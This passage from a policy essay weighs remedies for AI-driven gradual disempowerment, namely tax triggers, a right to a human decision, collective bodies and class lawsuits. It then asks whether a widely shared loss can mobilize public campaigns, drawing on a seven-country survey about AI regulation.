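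Indicators matter only if somebody acts on them. A legislature could pass a law now that automatically raises taxes on AI revenue if labor's share of national income falls below, say, 50%. This would commit the government while workers still had the power to demand it. Like a running total for the 200 policies, the law would respond to the combined effect of many small decisions. But Kulveit and colleagues list the right thresholds among the open research questions, and a later legislature could repeal the law. A government could also stop collecting the figures, as the EPA stopped estimating the value of the lives its rules save.

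A right to a human decision would let people insist that an official decide their case. European Union data protection law already restricts important decisions that computers make without human involvement. Such a right works best for someone like Baine, who knows something has gone wrong, and is little use to the bank customer who never hears about the cheaper loan. A stricter rule would require human judgment in certain decisions even if no one complained, which would also keep people in government who could refuse an improper order. But officials with hundreds of cases a day might still approve whatever the software recommended.

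Representative bodies can act for people who do not know that they have lost anything. A union could negotiate over the number of trainees a company hires without proving which applicants AI had shut out. A public agency could audit the bank's loan offers. Thomas and Bartolo cite the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who notes that laws on algorithms mostly protect individual rights, while European environmental law also has ways to establish harm to society as a whole. Smuha thinks AI needs something similar. Some courts have already heard cases from groups, including the Swiss women's association and the Urgenda Foundation, on behalf of people who could not easily sue alone.

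Collective lawsuits can also avoid the need to identify which 20% of the rejected applicants in the hiring example lost a job to AI. If each lost job was worth $10,000, the total loss was $100 million, and a court could award $2,000 to each of the 50,000 rejected applicants. Employers would pay for the full harm, but 80% of the money would go to people who had lost nothing to AI. The applicants would also need to show that the employers had broken a law, and hiring fewer people is usually legal. A lawsuit over software that illegally discriminates would have a better chance. Courts would probably find it hard to decide how much money to award people for having less say in government.

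Most of these measures require companies and countries to give up some of the benefits they adopt AI for. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule loses companies, the more reason they have to evade it, and a country that follows it alone may fall behind. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

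### Whether a shared loss can mobilize people

Campaigners may not need a victim, because a harm that threatens everyone gives everyone a reason to act. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) provides some support for this idea. It reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents in all seven countries tended to agree that AI requires regulation, and support did not differ significantly by occupation. Lundgren and Tallberg infer that worries about jobs are widely shared rather than confined to the workers most at risk.

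Respondents also chose between hypothetical sets of rules, and picked those that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. None of the choices included an individual victim. This result fits the American message test in which warnings about jobs did best, and the state laws on catastrophic risk that legislators passed before any catastrophe.

But agreeing with a survey statement takes much less effort than joining a campaign. Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask whether people would protest, donate or change their vote, and they did not compare a general harm with an identified victim. The lack of a difference between occupations could also mean that people in exposed jobs don't realize they are exposed. The preference for safety was strongest among people who expected AI to affect them personally, and many people may not expect this. In the Engagious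 sessions, for example, participants who used AI denied that it was making them dumber. Much of the loss of influence would begin in the workplace, but respondents had no clear preference between government authority and company self-regulation for workplace rules.

When many people share a loss, they can also be less likely to organize. Each person would gain little from a successful campaign and would benefit without taking part, so many will leave the work to others. A family that has lost a child has a much stronger reason to spend years on a campaign.

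For a better test, researchers could ask people to give up money or time, such as part of a payment or an evening at a meeting. They could randomly assign participants to read about a displaced worker, figures on declining human influence, or both. Even a good result might not last. Campaigns against most diffuse harms can wait for better evidence without losing their main source of pressure. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, employers and governments may be able to ignore a strike by the time the loss is obvious to workers.
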